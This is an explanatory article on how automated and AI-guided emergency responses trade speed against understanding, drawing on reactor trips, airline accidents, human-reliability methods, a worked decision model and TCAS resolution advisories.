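# Speed versus understanding in emergency responses guided by AI systems

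## What does it mean to reach a safe state without understanding why?

Aircraft, nuclear reactors and some road vehicles have automated systems that respond to danger faster than people can. Such a system can bring the machine to a state its engineers consider safe before anyone knows what went wrong or why the system responded as it did. Pilots and reactor operators have worked this way for decades. Regulators are now considering AI systems that learn their behaviour from data for similar work. These systems make it harder to decide when people should act on a system's response immediately, when they should wait until they understand it, and what they must find out afterwards.

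An airliner is flying in cloud when its collision-avoidance equipment tells the crew to climb. Pilots must follow this kind of instruction, called a resolution advisory, at once. The crew climb without seeing the other aircraft or knowing how it came to be in their way. At a nuclear power station, a measurement crosses a limit and control rods drop into the reactor core, ending the chain reaction within seconds. After this shutdown, called a reactor trip, the operators do not yet know whether a pump has failed, a pipe has broken or a sensor has given a false reading.

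In both scenes, engineers had worked out years earlier that moving away from a converging aircraft, or stopping the chain reaction, is the right response to a whole class of causes, so nobody has to identify the particular cause first. This kind of response is a holding action, meaning that it slows or stops the growth of the danger. Diagnosis, the work of finding out what failed or what is causing the emergency, can follow. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on cockpit emergency procedures, quotes an example from the handbook of the Cessna 172S, a small propeller aircraft. After an engine failure, "the most important task" is to keep flying the aeroplane, and the pilot should set the best glide speed as quickly as possible. That advice is the same whether the engine has run out of fuel or broken a part.

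### What counts as safe

In a safe state, the hazard is under control and people or machines can keep it that way for a stated time. Shutting down a nuclear reactor stops the chain reaction, but radioactive material in the fuel continues to give off heat, so the core still needs cooling. The International Atomic Energy Agency therefore defines two conditions in its nuclear safety and security glossary. In a "controlled state", the plant can fulfil its fundamental safety functions for long enough to let operators arrange what a safe state requires. In a "safe state", the reactor is subcritical, meaning that the chain reaction cannot sustain itself, and the plant can keep those functions stable "for a long time". A minute after a rapid shutdown, a reactor is at best in the controlled state. Operators monitor a few critical safety functions, such as core cooling, that must be maintained whatever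 has failed.

An aircraft in flight has no such resting place. It "cannot simply pull over", as Luis Mejias and Jonathan Roberts of Queensland University of Technology wrote in Aerospace Testing International in June 2026. The nearest counterpart in aviation is "continued safe flight and landing". In the US Federal Aviation Administration's advisory guidance on flight controls, *AC 25.671-1*, the phrase means that the aircraft can keep flying under control and land at an airport without requiring more skill or strength than an average pilot has.

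The same idea can be stated mathematically. *Characterization and Analysis of Emergency Landing Flight Envelopes with Graded Safety Specifications* (Lee, 2026) describes the usual approach, which counts an aircraft's current state as safe if the aircraft can be controlled all the way to touchdown without ever breaking a limit. Lee finds this yes-or-no test too strict for emergencies, in which a pilot may accept loads slightly beyond the normal range to gain the manoeuvring that a safe landing needs. In both versions, an aircraft's safety in the air depends on what is still possible. A gliding aircraft within reach of a runway may be safe in this sense now and unsafe three minutes later, even if nothing else fails.

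A car can stop in an emergency, but stopping does not always make it safe. The review *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the aim of a fail-safe manoeuvre as a "minimal risk condition", typically a stopped vehicle, for instance on the shoulder of the road. It treats every such condition as a safe state, $\mathcal{X}_{\text{MRC}} \subseteq \mathcal{X}_{\text{safe}}$, and requires the vehicle to get there in finite time while respecting its safety constraints on the way. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026), a paper on remotely driven vehicles, draws on researchers who reject that inclusion. They hold that a vehicle can reach its minimal risk condition and still "exceed the accepted risk threshold" for a safe state. A car stopped in a live motorway lane supports their stricter usage. The contingency-planning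 review also warns that the manoeuvre itself could cause a collision if traffic departs from the planner's assumptions.

The *Safe State* entry in the IADC Lexicon, a glossary for oil and gas drilling contractors, adds two qualifications: some safe states exist only while something keeps controlling the process, and a state that is safe in one respect can make a different hazard more likely. The Cessna handbook's fire procedure is a small example of the second problem. The pilot restores electrical power only once the fire is out, and only if the flight to the nearest suitable landing place needs it. Until then, the fire is contained but the pilot is flying without much of the aircraft's electrical equipment.

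### Three meanings of "understanding"

Saying that a crew did not understand an emergency can mean that they did not know what was happening, such as where the other aircraft was or which pipe had broken. It can also mean that they did not know which measurement, rule or learned pattern made the automated system respond as it did, or that they could not tell whether the present condition would last.

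Operators can understand one part of an emergency without understanding the rest. They may know that a reactor tripped because pressure fell below a limit without knowing why the pressure fell. They may also know roughly how long their cooling water will last, from the level in a tank and how fast it is dropping, and know little else. An explanation is the information a system presents to people about why it recommends or took an action. "Pressure low" is a good explanation of the trip but almost useless for diagnosing why the pressure fell.

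Human performance researchers study much of this question as situation awareness. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) uses the engineer Mica Endsley's standard definition, which has three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting their status into the near future. Perception and comprehension together amount to knowing what is happening, and people need projection to judge whether a condition will last. The definition has no separate level for the automation's own reasons, though pilots ask about them. *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, by Barshi, Degani and colleagues, recalls Earl Wiener's cockpit observations from when automated flight controls were new to airliners. Pilots wanted to know what the automation was doing, why, how they had got into their present situation, and what would come next.

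*Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus, 2020) describes how the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) estimates how likely operators are to fail at a task. The method separates understanding from action by dividing operators' work into five functions: detection, understanding, decisionmaking, carrying out the action, and coordination between teams. Understanding here means fitting information into a mental model to make sense of the situation. A critical task may require all five functions or only one, so the method allows for an action that succeeds even though the person performing it has not made sense of the situation.

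### How much time each stage allows

Available time is the time between the first sign of trouble and the moment when action comes too late, or, in the NRC's wording, the time available "before undesired consequences occur". What counts is how it compares with the time that people require. Xing and colleagues treat both as uncertain quantities and calculate the probability $P_t$ that the required time exceeds the available time. They combine it with $P_c$, the probability that the crew fail for some other reason, such as misreading the situation or carrying out an action wrongly:

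$$P_{\text{failure}} = 1 - (1 - P_c)(1 - P_t)$$

Suppose, for illustration, that a crew with enough time would handle a problem correctly 98 times in 100, but that there is a 30 per cent chance they need longer than they have. The formula gives a failure probability of about 31 per cent. A holding action that gives the crew more time could reduce that a great deal, whereas making them even better at the problem would barely change it.

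Emergencies pass through stages that differ in time scale and in the understanding they call for.

| Stage | Rough time scale | What people need to know | What can usually wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Seconds | What the warning requires them to do | The cause, and the system's reasons |
| Stabilising | Minutes | Key measurements, and whether the condition is holding | The full cause |
| Diagnosis | Hours | What failed and what is still happening | A complete account of the system's reasons |
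| Investigation | Days to months | The cause, the system's reasons, and whether the repaired machine will stay safe | Nothing that bears on a return to service |

The times are order-of-magnitude estimates, and they depend on the machine as much as on the people. A pilot who has lost engine power may have only minutes to do everything before landing, while operators of a reactor with working cooling have time for a long diagnosis. To stabilise a reactor, nuclear operators use symptom-based procedures, which are keyed to measured conditions so that a crew can follow them before knowing the cause. The last stage is the post-trip review, the investigation that a nuclear plant completes after an unplanned shutdown and before restart.

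The divisions in the table are less clean in practice. Judging whether a condition will last usually takes some diagnosis, because an undiscovered leak can empty the tank the estimate relied on. Failures can also be hidden. The FAA uses the term "exposure time" for the interval between one confirmation that a part is working and the next, during which nobody can be sure that it works. The hardest case is when the automation itself may be at fault. A false sensor reading can trigger a correct response to a danger that does not exist, and if the system keeps responding, the crew may need to know why within minutes, although the table places that question much later.

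### Programmed automation and learned systems

Most of what people in aviation and nuclear operations know about these problems comes from programmed automation, which follows rules written by engineers. A learned system gets its responses from training on data or in simulation. In the most common method, an algorithm runs labelled examples through the model, measures how far the output is from the expected answer, and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the difference. In reinforcement learning, the model acts in an environment and the algorithm adjusts it according to rewards and penalties. Either method typically produces a large collection of numbers. Engineers write no rule for responding when pressure falls below a certain value, and the trained system may not contain one that they could recover.

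Programmed automation can confuse its users too. Barshi and colleagues describe designs whose behaviour is completely predictable to the designer but looks random to the pilot. For example, pulling back on the control column may stop an unwanted movement caused by one automatic function but not one caused by another, and the pilot may not know which function is at work. They trace such gaps in understanding to the chain of models between designer and user. The cockpit display leaves out much of the machine's detail, and the pilot's mental model is simpler still, fades without practice and suffers under stress. Somebody can still look up the rule behind the automation's behaviour, even if the pilot has no time to do so in the moment.

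That assurance is weaker with a learned system. In Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) says that the complexity of these models makes them harder to verify than rule-based software, and it accepts that engineers may not always be able to open the "black box". The loss is greatest when there is time to investigate. A pilot with five seconds to act has about as little chance of consulting a rule in a manual as of interpreting a pattern spread over millions of parameters. An investigator with five months can trace a programmed response back to its rule, but a learned response may have no reason that people can read, however long they look. The system's own explanation does not settle the matter, because it can be plausible without describing the computation that produced the action.

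EASA therefore separates "operational explainability", which concerns what end users need, at a suitable level of detail and with suitable timing, from explainability for development and "post-ops" purposes. It also treats the recording of data for accident investigators as a separate topic. Real systems will mix conventional and learned automation. In EASA's scheme, an AI-based system consists of several conventional subsystems and at least one that contains a learned component. Lessons from older automation therefore carry over unevenly. What aviation knows about how people respond to a sudden alarm probably applies whatever produced the alarm, but its methods for tracing a fault to a line of logic may not work for a learned component.

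### Three roles for the system

A system may advise a person, who then decides and acts. It may also act unless a person objects, or act alone. EASA's classification is roughly similar. At Level 1, the end user makes the decisions and carries out every action. At Level 2, the system can select and carry out actions, but the user keeps full oversight and can override it at any time. At Level 3, the system has full authority, and a person either monitors it from a distance or is not involved. Issue 02 gave guidance only for the first two levels. EASA (2026) extended the guidance to Level 3 in a proposed Issue 03, which it put out for comment until August.

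These roles are harder to tell apart when time is short. If objecting takes ten seconds and the danger arrives in five, a system that nominally waits for objections is in effect acting alone. A resolution advisory is formally advice, since the pilot moves the controls, but a pilot who must comply at once is carrying out the manoeuvre more than judging whether it is right.

Over-reliance means following a system's wrong advice or, if the system acts unless someone objects, failing to object when it is wrong. People can also err by rejecting advice that was right. A crew in a cockpit or control room with only seconds to act often cannot check the advice, so right and wrong advice may look identical when they have to decide. Any practice of immediate compliance therefore accepts some over-reliance in exchange for speed.

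## What does it cost to wait, and what does it cost to hurry?

On 15 January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549 hit a flock of Canada geese shortly after leaving New York's LaGuardia Airport, and both engines lost almost all their thrust. Three and a half minutes later the captain, Chesley Sullenberger, landed the Airbus A320 on the Hudson River, and all 155 people aboard survived. Investigators later used a simulator to measure what the crew would have lost by pausing to think.

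### Thirty-five seconds over New York

According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010), the captain took control about 12 seconds after the bird strike. Five seconds later he called for the checklist for a failure of both engines. One minute after the strike he told controllers that he did not think they could reach LaGuardia and that they might end up in the river. It took him another 74 seconds to rule out Teterboro, an airport in New Jersey.

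To test whether the plane could have reached a runway, pilots repeated the flight in a simulator from a point just before the engines lost thrust. The investigators discarded five of the 20 runs because of poor data or simulator faults. In the remaining 15, the pilots turned towards an airport immediately, and eight runs ended in a landing: five of seven attempts at one LaGuardia runway, two of six at another, and one of two at Teterboro. These pilots knew what was coming and had been briefed on the manoeuvre. The investigators therefore also tried a return to LaGuardia after a 35-second delay, to allow for the time a real crew needs to recognise how much thrust is gone and choose a course, but that attempt failed.

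A single failed run cannot establish a probability, but the physics makes the result believable. An aircraft at 200 knots covers nearly two nautical miles in 35 seconds, and this one was gliding with little height to spare. MPR News' *A final look at Flight 1549* (2010) reported that the tests showed Sullenberger could have made it back safely. That is true only of a pilot who starts the turn immediately, without taking time to find out what has happened.

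The delay ruled out the runways, but turning immediately was also risky. Sullenberger told investigators that turning for LaGuardia would have been "an irrevocable choice, eliminating all other options". The direct route crossed Manhattan, and even briefed pilots missed the runway in nearly half of the usable simulator runs. The NTSB concluded that the river gave the best chance of a survivable accident. Waiting was acceptable on this flight because the option that remained after a minute was survivable.

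The crew also spent time on diagnosis that could not help them. Airbus had written the three-page checklist for a failure above 20,000 feet, and this aircraft never got much above 3,000. The first officer spent 30 to 40 seconds trying to restart engines that were beyond restarting, because he had no way of knowing how badly the birds had damaged them. The two pilots finished about a third of the checklist and never reached the part about ditching. Sullenberger had started the auxiliary power unit, a small generator in the tail, without waiting to reach that step in the checklist. This kept the electrical supply going and preserved the flight-control protections against a stall, which was useful whatever had happened to the engines.

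### The wrong engine

On 8 January 1989, a fan blade broke in the left engine of a British Midland Boeing 737-400 climbing out of London. The crew felt heavy vibration and smelt burning. They throttled back the healthy right engine within about half a minute and shut it down a little over two minutes after the vibration began. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch found in its 1990 report that they had reacted prematurely, contrary to their training, and without taking in the engine instrument readings.

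The vibration and noise died away as the pilots throttled back the right engine, because disconnecting the automatic throttle had also let the damaged left engine settle. They took this as confirmation that the right engine was at fault. The captain later began to review what they had seen, but a radio call interrupted him. The left engine kept running for most of the diversion to East Midlands Airport and failed on the final approach, nearly 20 minutes after the first vibration. The aircraft crashed by the M1 motorway near Kegworth, killing 47 people.

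The crew of TransAsia Flight 235, an ATR 72 with two propeller engines, had much less time. Shortly after take-off from Taipei on 4 February 2015, a faulty signal led an automatic system to feather the right propeller, turning its blades edge-on to the air to reduce drag, and to raise the power of the left engine. About five seconds after the warning, the captain announced that he was pulling back the left engine, the one still driving the aircraft. The crew cut off that engine's fuel about 46 seconds after the warning, and the aircraft crashed just under two minutes after the warning. Of the 58 people aboard, 43 died. Taiwan's Aviation Safety Council found that the crew had acted without following the documented steps for identifying the failed engine.

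Neither crew needed to act that fast. Both aircraft types can fly on one engine, and on the TransAsia flight programmed automation had already made the urgent adjustments. Spending another half-minute comparing the instruments for the two engines would have done little harm, as long as one pilot kept flying. These accidents cannot show how common such haste is, and they are poor evidence of how often speed helps, because crews who shut down the correct engine just as quickly do not end up in accident reports.

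### How quickly do people work out what is wrong?

Nuclear risk analysts have tried to quantify how much extra time helps a crew. A time-reliability curve gives the estimated chance that a crew has still failed to diagnose an event after a given number of minutes. The best-known version is in Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, published in final form in 1983. Analysts usually call the handbook THERP, after its method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. The handbook's standard values for a control-room team facing one abnormal event are as follows.

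| Time since a clear sign of trouble | Estimated chance of no correct diagnosis |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1 (certain) |
| 10 minutes | 1 in 10 |
| 20 minutes | 1 in 100 |
| 30 minutes | 1 in 1,000 |
| 60 minutes | 1 in 10,000 |

The estimated probability of failure falls tenfold with each extra ten minutes between the tenth minute and the thirtieth. Most of the absolute benefit comes early. Going from 10 to 20 minutes prevents nine failures in every hundred events, while going from 30 to 60 prevents fewer than one in a thousand. Many nuclear plants have automatic systems that can cope without the operators for the first 30 minutes. On these figures, the operators have a very good chance of knowing what is wrong by then.

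These round numbers rest largely on expert judgment, because serious reactor accidents are too rare to supply the data. Swain and Guttmann (1980) listed expert opinion among their sources in the draft of the same handbook, *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, and offered their probabilities for "gross comparisons among plants". The draft had no table of diagnosis against time. The final version put wide margins around the estimates. At 20 minutes the margin was a factor of ten either way, so "1 in 100" could mean anything from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000. The choice of starting point matters nearly as much. An analyst who starts the clock at a second alarm, ten minutes after the first, turns a 30-minute diagnosis into a 20-minute one and makes failure look ten times as likely.

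Simulator experiments support the general shape. Boring and Gertman (2016), in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Training Course*, describe a programme that the Electric Power Research Institute, a research body funded by US utilities, ran in the 1980s. Researchers watched crews from six plants deal with 117 tasks and gathered more than 1,000 data points. The results supported a strong link between time and response when time was limited, but not the other influences that the researchers had expected to matter. The method that came out of this work, called HCR/ORE, treats crews' response times as lognormally distributed. If half of all crews respond within $T_{1/2}$, the chance that a crew has not responded by time $T$ is

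$$P(T) = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln(T/T_{1/2})}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function and $\sigma$ measures how much crews differ. For immediate responses at pressurised-water reactors, the average $\sigma$ was 0.57. If the median response takes two minutes, about 11 per cent of crews will still not have responded after four minutes, and fewer than 1 per cent after eight.

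Boring and Gertman warn that this curve gives the probability of non-response, not of error. The Kegworth crew would count as a success on it because they responded quickly, even though they shut down the wrong engine.

Later methods give more weight to whether the available time suits the task. SPAR-H, a simplified method that the NRC uses, starts from a 1 in 100 chance of a failed diagnosis and multiplies it by factors for the circumstances. In the student worksheets from *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* (Kelly and Boring, 2009), "barely adequate" time (no more than two-thirds of what the task normally needs) multiplies the probability by 10. Extra time multiplies it by 0.1, and more than double the normal time multiplies it by 0.01. If time is inadequate, the worksheets treat failure as certain. Extreme stress multiplies the probability by 5, so a crew with barely adequate time and extreme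 stress has an estimated failure probability of $0.01 \times 10 \times 5$, or one half.

On these worksheets, the reductions for generous time apply only if the crew has more than 30 minutes. A crew with 15 minutes for a five-minute diagnosis gets no reduction, which seems too strict for a simple problem. THERP has the opposite weakness, because its standard curve gives 15 minutes the same value whether the diagnosis is easy or hard. SPAR-H also shares the older method's uncertainties, since its developers derived its error probabilities from THERP.

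The formula given earlier, which treats running out of time separately from getting things wrong, comes from IDHEAS, the NRC's newer family of methods. To analyze how a crew could get things wrong, Xing, Parry and colleagues (2017), in *An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS)*, trace specific failures, such as dismissing a critical reading or ending the search for data too early. Expert judgment is still central, because a panel estimated the error probabilities, though with a more structured procedure than in the 1980s.

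### A small model of waiting

None of these methods determines the best time to act on a recommendation that might be wrong. The model below is an original illustration with invented numbers and is not suitable for use in a cockpit or control room.

A system recommends an action, and the recommendation is right with probability $p_0$. People can act on it now or investigate first. Investigation removes the remaining error at rate $k$, so that after a wait of $t$ the chance of acting wrongly has fallen to $(1-p_0)e^{-kt}$. Irrecoverable damage arrives at rate $h$, which means that the chance of getting through the wait without it is $e^{-ht}$. The average time to find an error is $1/k$, and the average time to damage is $1/h$. A wrong action costs $L_w$ and the damage costs $L_d$. The expected loss from waiting for a time $t$ is then

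$$J(t) = L_d\,(1 - e^{-ht}) + L_w\,(1-p_0)\,e^{-(k+h)t}$$

The first term is the cost of delay. The second is the cost of haste, and it counts only if the damage has not already happened. Differentiating gives

$$J'(t) = e^{-ht}\left[L_d h - L_w (1-p_0)(k+h)\,e^{-kt}\right]$$

The expression in brackets grows with $t$. If it starts out negative, waiting pays until it reaches zero, at

$$t^* = \frac{1}{k}\ln\!\left[(1-p_0)\left(1+\frac{k}{h}\right)\frac{L_w}{L_d}\right]$$

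If this is negative, the best wait is zero. The condition for acting at once can also be written as

$$(1-p_0)\,L_w \le L_d\,\frac{h}{h+k}$$

The fraction on the right is the chance that damage occurs before the investigation would find an error. People should act immediately if the expected harm from a wrong action is no greater than the damage they risk by investigating first.

In the examples below, the two costs are equal, and losses are percentages of that cost. The last row adds a holding action to the first example.

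| Situation | $1/k$ | $1/h$ | $p_0$ | Best wait | Loss if people act at once | Loss with the best wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast emergency | 20 s | 10 s | 0.90 | None | 10% | 10% |
| Slow emergency | 5 min | 500 min | 0.90 | 11.6 min | 10% | 3.3% |
| Slow, better system | 5 min | 500 min | 0.99 | 3 s | 1% | 1% |
| Fast, with a holding action | 20 s | 1 hour | 0.90 | 58 s | 10% | 2.1% |

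In the fast emergency, damage has a two-in-three chance of occurring before the investigation would find an error. A ten-second pause raises the expected loss from 10 to about 65 per cent. Acting at once is still best even if the recommendation is only 40 per cent likely to be right. This result is uncomfortable, but it follows from the assumption that waiting is nearly as bad as the worst mistake.

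That assumption fails if a wrong action is much worse than what delay would cause. If $L_w$ is ten times $L_d$, the best wait in the same emergency is about eight seconds. Flight 1549 was closer to this case. The immediate effect of waiting was to put the runways out of reach, but the plane could still land on the river. A failed attempt to return could have ended in a crash among Manhattan's buildings.

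The slow emergency is closer to a reactor whose cooling is working, and 11.6 minutes of investigation cuts its expected loss by two-thirds. The assumed five minutes for $1/k$ is not far from the THERP table, where a tenfold reduction every ten minutes gives a value of about 4.3 minutes.

### Which accuracy figure?

Raising $p_0$ from 0.90 to 0.99 shortens the best wait in the slow emergency from more than eleven minutes to three seconds. A crew that believes the higher figure therefore has almost no reason to investigate, which could be a mistake if the figure doesn't hold for the emergency they are facing.

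A system's average accuracy can hide poor performance in unusual events. A system that is right 99.9 per cent of the time in familiar events, and 82 per cent of the time in the one event in twenty that is unusual, is right about 99 per cent of the time overall. If the crew can tell that an event is unusual, they should wait about 14.5 minutes, but they may not be able to tell. Engineers test a learned system on recorded or simulated events, so its measured accuracy is a good guide only to the extent that the real emergency resembles those events. Programmed automation has the same problem when its designers have not foreseen the situation, just as the people who wrote the A320 checklist had not foreseen a double engine failure at 3,000 feet.

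In this example, overestimating the system's accuracy does more harm than underestimating it. If the true figure is 0.90 and people act almost at once because they believe it is 0.99, their expected loss is about 6.7 percentage points higher than necessary. If the true figure is 0.99 and they wait 11.6 minutes out of misplaced caution, the extra loss is about 1.4 points. Doubt about an accuracy figure is therefore a reason to investigate when the danger grows slowly. When it grows fast, the crew should do the same thing whether or not they doubt the figure, and the only remedy is to have tested the system properly beforehand.

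### Buying time with a holding action

A holding action lowers $h$. In the last row of the table, people facing the fast emergency first take a holding action that lengthens the average time to damage from ten seconds to an hour. They can then spend about a minute checking the recommendation, and the expected loss falls from 10 to 2.1 per cent, even though the system is no more accurate and the people investigate no faster.

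This eases the conflict between speed and understanding because the holding action can be taken quickly, and only the second action depends on the diagnosis. In the example, the holding action is worth taking if its cost is below about 8 per cent of the cost of the damage. A reactor trip that turns out to be unnecessary means some lost production and a restart, which is a small loss compared with a damaged core.

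A holding action must work at least as quickly as the action it postpones, though, or the damage will happen first. It must not make another hazard worse, and it should preserve the evidence people need for the diagnosis. Throttling back an engine looks like a cautious, reversible step, but at Kegworth the vibration stopped when the crew did this, and they wrongly concluded that they had found the fault. In some emergencies, the only holding action available is weak. Flying at a good gliding speed gives the crew of an aircraft without engine power more time before it reaches the ground, but it can't stop the descent.

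### What the model leaves out

The model treats damage as equally likely in every second, but many emergencies have something more like a deadline. If a crew knew that a runway would stay within gliding range for exactly 20 seconds, and that nothing else would go wrong in the meantime, they could investigate for nearly all of that time without adding risk, as long as they left enough time to make the turn. In reality, crews know the deadline only roughly, and each option may have a different one. On Flight 1549, the river was still within reach after the runways were too far away.

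The constant rate $k$ also overstates the benefit of investigating, because looking longer doesn't always help. Evidence can mislead, as it did at Kegworth, and an interruption can end a review before it starts. Stress can also make investigation less effective. Sullenberger described his attention narrowing to the flight path, and the NTSB found that workload and stress contributed to his difficulty in holding his intended speed on the final approach. The formula also leaves out two other effects: investigation can take attention from flying, and two pilots can divide the work so that one flies while the other investigates.

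The model also allows only one action, which is either right or wrong, with a fixed loss for each outcome. Real actions may be partly right, or easy to undo if people notice the mistake in time. Being able to undo an action lowers $L_w$, which favours acting sooner.

Nobody can estimate $p_0$, $k$, $h$ and the two costs in the first ten seconds of an emergency, so the people who write the procedures have to do it beforehand. For some cockpit warnings, they have concluded that the pilot should respond within five seconds and ask questions later.

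## How do pilots act within seconds on warnings they cannot check?

The five-second response is to warnings from the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which at least 25,000 aircraft carry. TCAS is programmed automation that works independently of air traffic control and is the last resort when controllers and pilots have failed to keep two aircraft apart. Most of the following account of how it works comes from the *ACAS Guide* (2025), a manual by EUROCONTROL, the European organisation for air navigation safety.

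### From first contact to "clear of conflict"

About once a second, TCAS sends a radio query to the transponders of nearby aircraft. The time a reply takes gives the distance, and the reply contains the other aircraft's altitude. TCAS then estimates how long the two aircraft have before they are closest, by dividing the distance $r$ by the speed at which it is shrinking:

$$\tau = \frac{r}{|\dot r|}$$

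Two jets six nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots have 24 seconds before they meet. At 200 knots they would have 108 seconds, so a warning based on distance alone would come too late in the first case or too early in the second.

If the time to closest approach is short and the vertical gap is small or shrinking, the crew first receive a traffic advisory ("Traffic, traffic"). The advisory comes 15 to 48 seconds before the closest approach, with more warning at higher altitudes, according to *GM1 SPO.OP.205 Airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS)*, training guidance from the UK's aviation regulator, the CAA. The pilots look for the other aircraft and get ready, but they must not manoeuvre on this warning alone.

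If the danger persists, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, typically with 15 to 35 seconds left. It selects a climb or a descent by comparing the vertical distance each would produce. Its advisories never include turns, because it measures the direction of other aircraft too coarsely. If both aircraft have TCAS, their units coordinate over a data link so that one crew climbs while the other descends. If both units pick the same direction at the same moment, the one with the higher transponder address reverses its choice.

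These calculations are based on a standard pilot, who the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, assumes will start to respond within five seconds and accelerate the aircraft vertically at 0.25 g, a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity. This changes the vertical speed by about 480 feet per minute every second, so an aircraft in level flight takes just over three seconds to reach the 1,500 feet per minute of a normal "climb" advisory. If the advisory comes 25 seconds before the closest approach, a standard pilot gains about 460 feet by then, while a pilot who takes ten seconds to start gains only about 335 feet.

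TCAS repeats its assessment every second and may tell the crew to climb faster, level off or reverse direction. Once the danger has passed, they hear "clear of conflict" and return to the path the controller had given them. The UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, the British version of the operating rule, requires pilots to report the advisory as soon as their workload permits. The controller must then not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports "clear of conflict".

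### What stands in for an explanation

A pilot who hears the collision-avoidance advisory "Climb, climb" is told what to do but not why, and has no good way to check it. The cockpit traffic display can be wrong about another aircraft's direction by up to 30 degrees. Looking out of the window is not much more reliable, because the aircraft in view may not be the one that triggered the advisory, or its crew may be about to follow an advisory of their own. EUROCONTROL holds that nobody can reliably judge whether an advisory was necessary until investigators have examined the recordings.

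Engineers therefore check the warning logic beforehand by running it through large numbers of simulated encounters, and aviation authorities monitor how it performs in service. Monitoring has also exposed problems with the wording of the warnings. An older advisory told pilots to "adjust vertical speed", and a study found 15 cases over two years in French airspace in which they adjusted it the wrong way. The current version, 7.1, replaced that instruction with "level off, level off", which needs little interpretation. Crews rehearse the response in simulators so that they only have to recognise the instruction and follow it.

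Compliance is mandatory largely because the two aircraft depend on each other. A pilot who ignores an advisory also restricts what the other aircraft's TCAS can do, and EUROCONTROL warns that the risk can then be greater than if the aircraft had no TCAS. Pilots may decline an advisory only if following it would endanger their own aircraft. For example, a stall warning takes priority. Even then, they must not manoeuvre in the opposite direction.

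Because pilots act without checking, they make a fair number of unnecessary manoeuvres. Most resolution advisories occur in the last 2,000 feet before an aircraft levels off, when TCAS detects a fast climb or descent towards another aircraft but has no information that the autopilot is about to stop it. Following such an advisory usually moves the aircraft a few hundred feet from its assigned path. Under the waiting model, investigating first makes no sense, because an unnecessary manoeuvre does little harm and a collision could be seconds away.

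None of this justifies assuming that the airspace is clear when TCAS gives no warning. In 2006 a Boeing 737 and an Embraer business jet collided over Brazil, killing all 154 people on the Boeing. Both aircraft had TCAS, but the Embraer's transponder had stopped working without its crew noticing, so the Boeing's TCAS could not detect the Embraer, and the Embraer's own TCAS was disabled.

### Überlingen

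On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev 154 passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich, working alone at two workstations, noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend because of crossing traffic. Seven seconds later, the Tupolev's crew received a TCAS command to climb, and the Boeing's crew received one to descend.

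The Boeing's crew followed their advisory. On the Tupolev, the co-pilot pointed out that their advisory was to climb, but another pilot answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller did not know about either advisory and repeated the instruction to descend. The aircraft collided about 36 seconds after the advisories began, and all 71 people aboard died.

The Tupolev's crew had a reason to descend, since the controller had mentioned the other aircraft, but none to climb. The controller's explanation was partly wrong, because he placed the Boeing to their right when it was approaching from the left. The crew thus received a plausible explanation from a person and a conflicting, unexplained instruction from a machine, and the person's information was less up to date.

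The collision also exposed a weakness in TCAS. The version then in use could reverse an advisory that was not working, but it failed to do so when two aircraft were climbing or descending together within 100 feet of each other. The same failure had occurred over Japan in January 2001, when the crew of a Boeing 747 obeyed a controller's instruction to descend instead of an advisory to climb. Last-second manoeuvres prevented a collision with a DC-10 but injured 100 people. Version 7.1 detects this pattern and can reverse the advisory for the crew who are following it, if at least ten seconds have passed since the first advisory and at least four remain.

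According to a letter from ICAO to its member states, pilots were already supposed to follow the resolution advisory over a conflicting controller's instruction under training objectives from 1997. But German investigators concluded in 2004 that the regulations and manuals as a whole had been incomplete and partly contradictory. Four months after the collision, the European air traffic management programme (EATMP) published a safety letter, *Interaction ATC and Pilots during an ACAS event* (2002), which set out the duties of pilots and controllers on a single page. In 2003, ICAO made it explicit in its operating procedures that pilots must follow the advisory even against a controller's instruction.

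### How often do pilots comply?

Resolution advisories are rare. Drozdowski and Michalski (2020), in *What's Going On Up There?*, counted one for every 6,567 flight hours, or about one every eight years for a pilot who flies 800 hours a year.

Michalski and Drozdowski later published a fuller analysis of radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace, *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (2022). They examined 1,176 first advisories from a 12-month period, all lasting at least eight seconds. They could not score 144 of them because the radar messages lacked the necessary detail. They scored the rest by two methods. Method A compares the aircraft's vertical speed after eight seconds with the speed the advisory required. Method B allows for the five-second reaction time and for the time an aircraft needs to change its vertical speed.

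| Response after 8 seconds | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 38% | 55% |
| Right direction, but too weak | 24% | 31% |
| No measurable response | No separate category | 9% |
| Opposite direction | 34% | 1% |
| Excessive | 4% | 4% |

Method B's overall figures leave out some of the shorter "level off" advisories, but adding them back from the study's other tables barely changes the percentages.

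An example shows how the two methods can produce such different figures for opposite responses. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 2,100 feet per minute when its crew receive a "level off" advisory. A pilot who reacts after exactly five seconds, with the standard acceleration, will still be climbing at about 650 feet per minute three seconds later. Method A can count this correct response as opposite because the aircraft is still going up. Method B counts a response as opposite only if the pilot changed the vertical speed in the wrong direction. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, an appeal by the international controllers' federation IFATCA, repeated the Method A figure as evidence that a third of pilots had manoeuvred the wrong way. Michalski and Drozdowski themselves suspect that Method A overcounts opposite responses, though they want recordings from the aircraft to confirm it.

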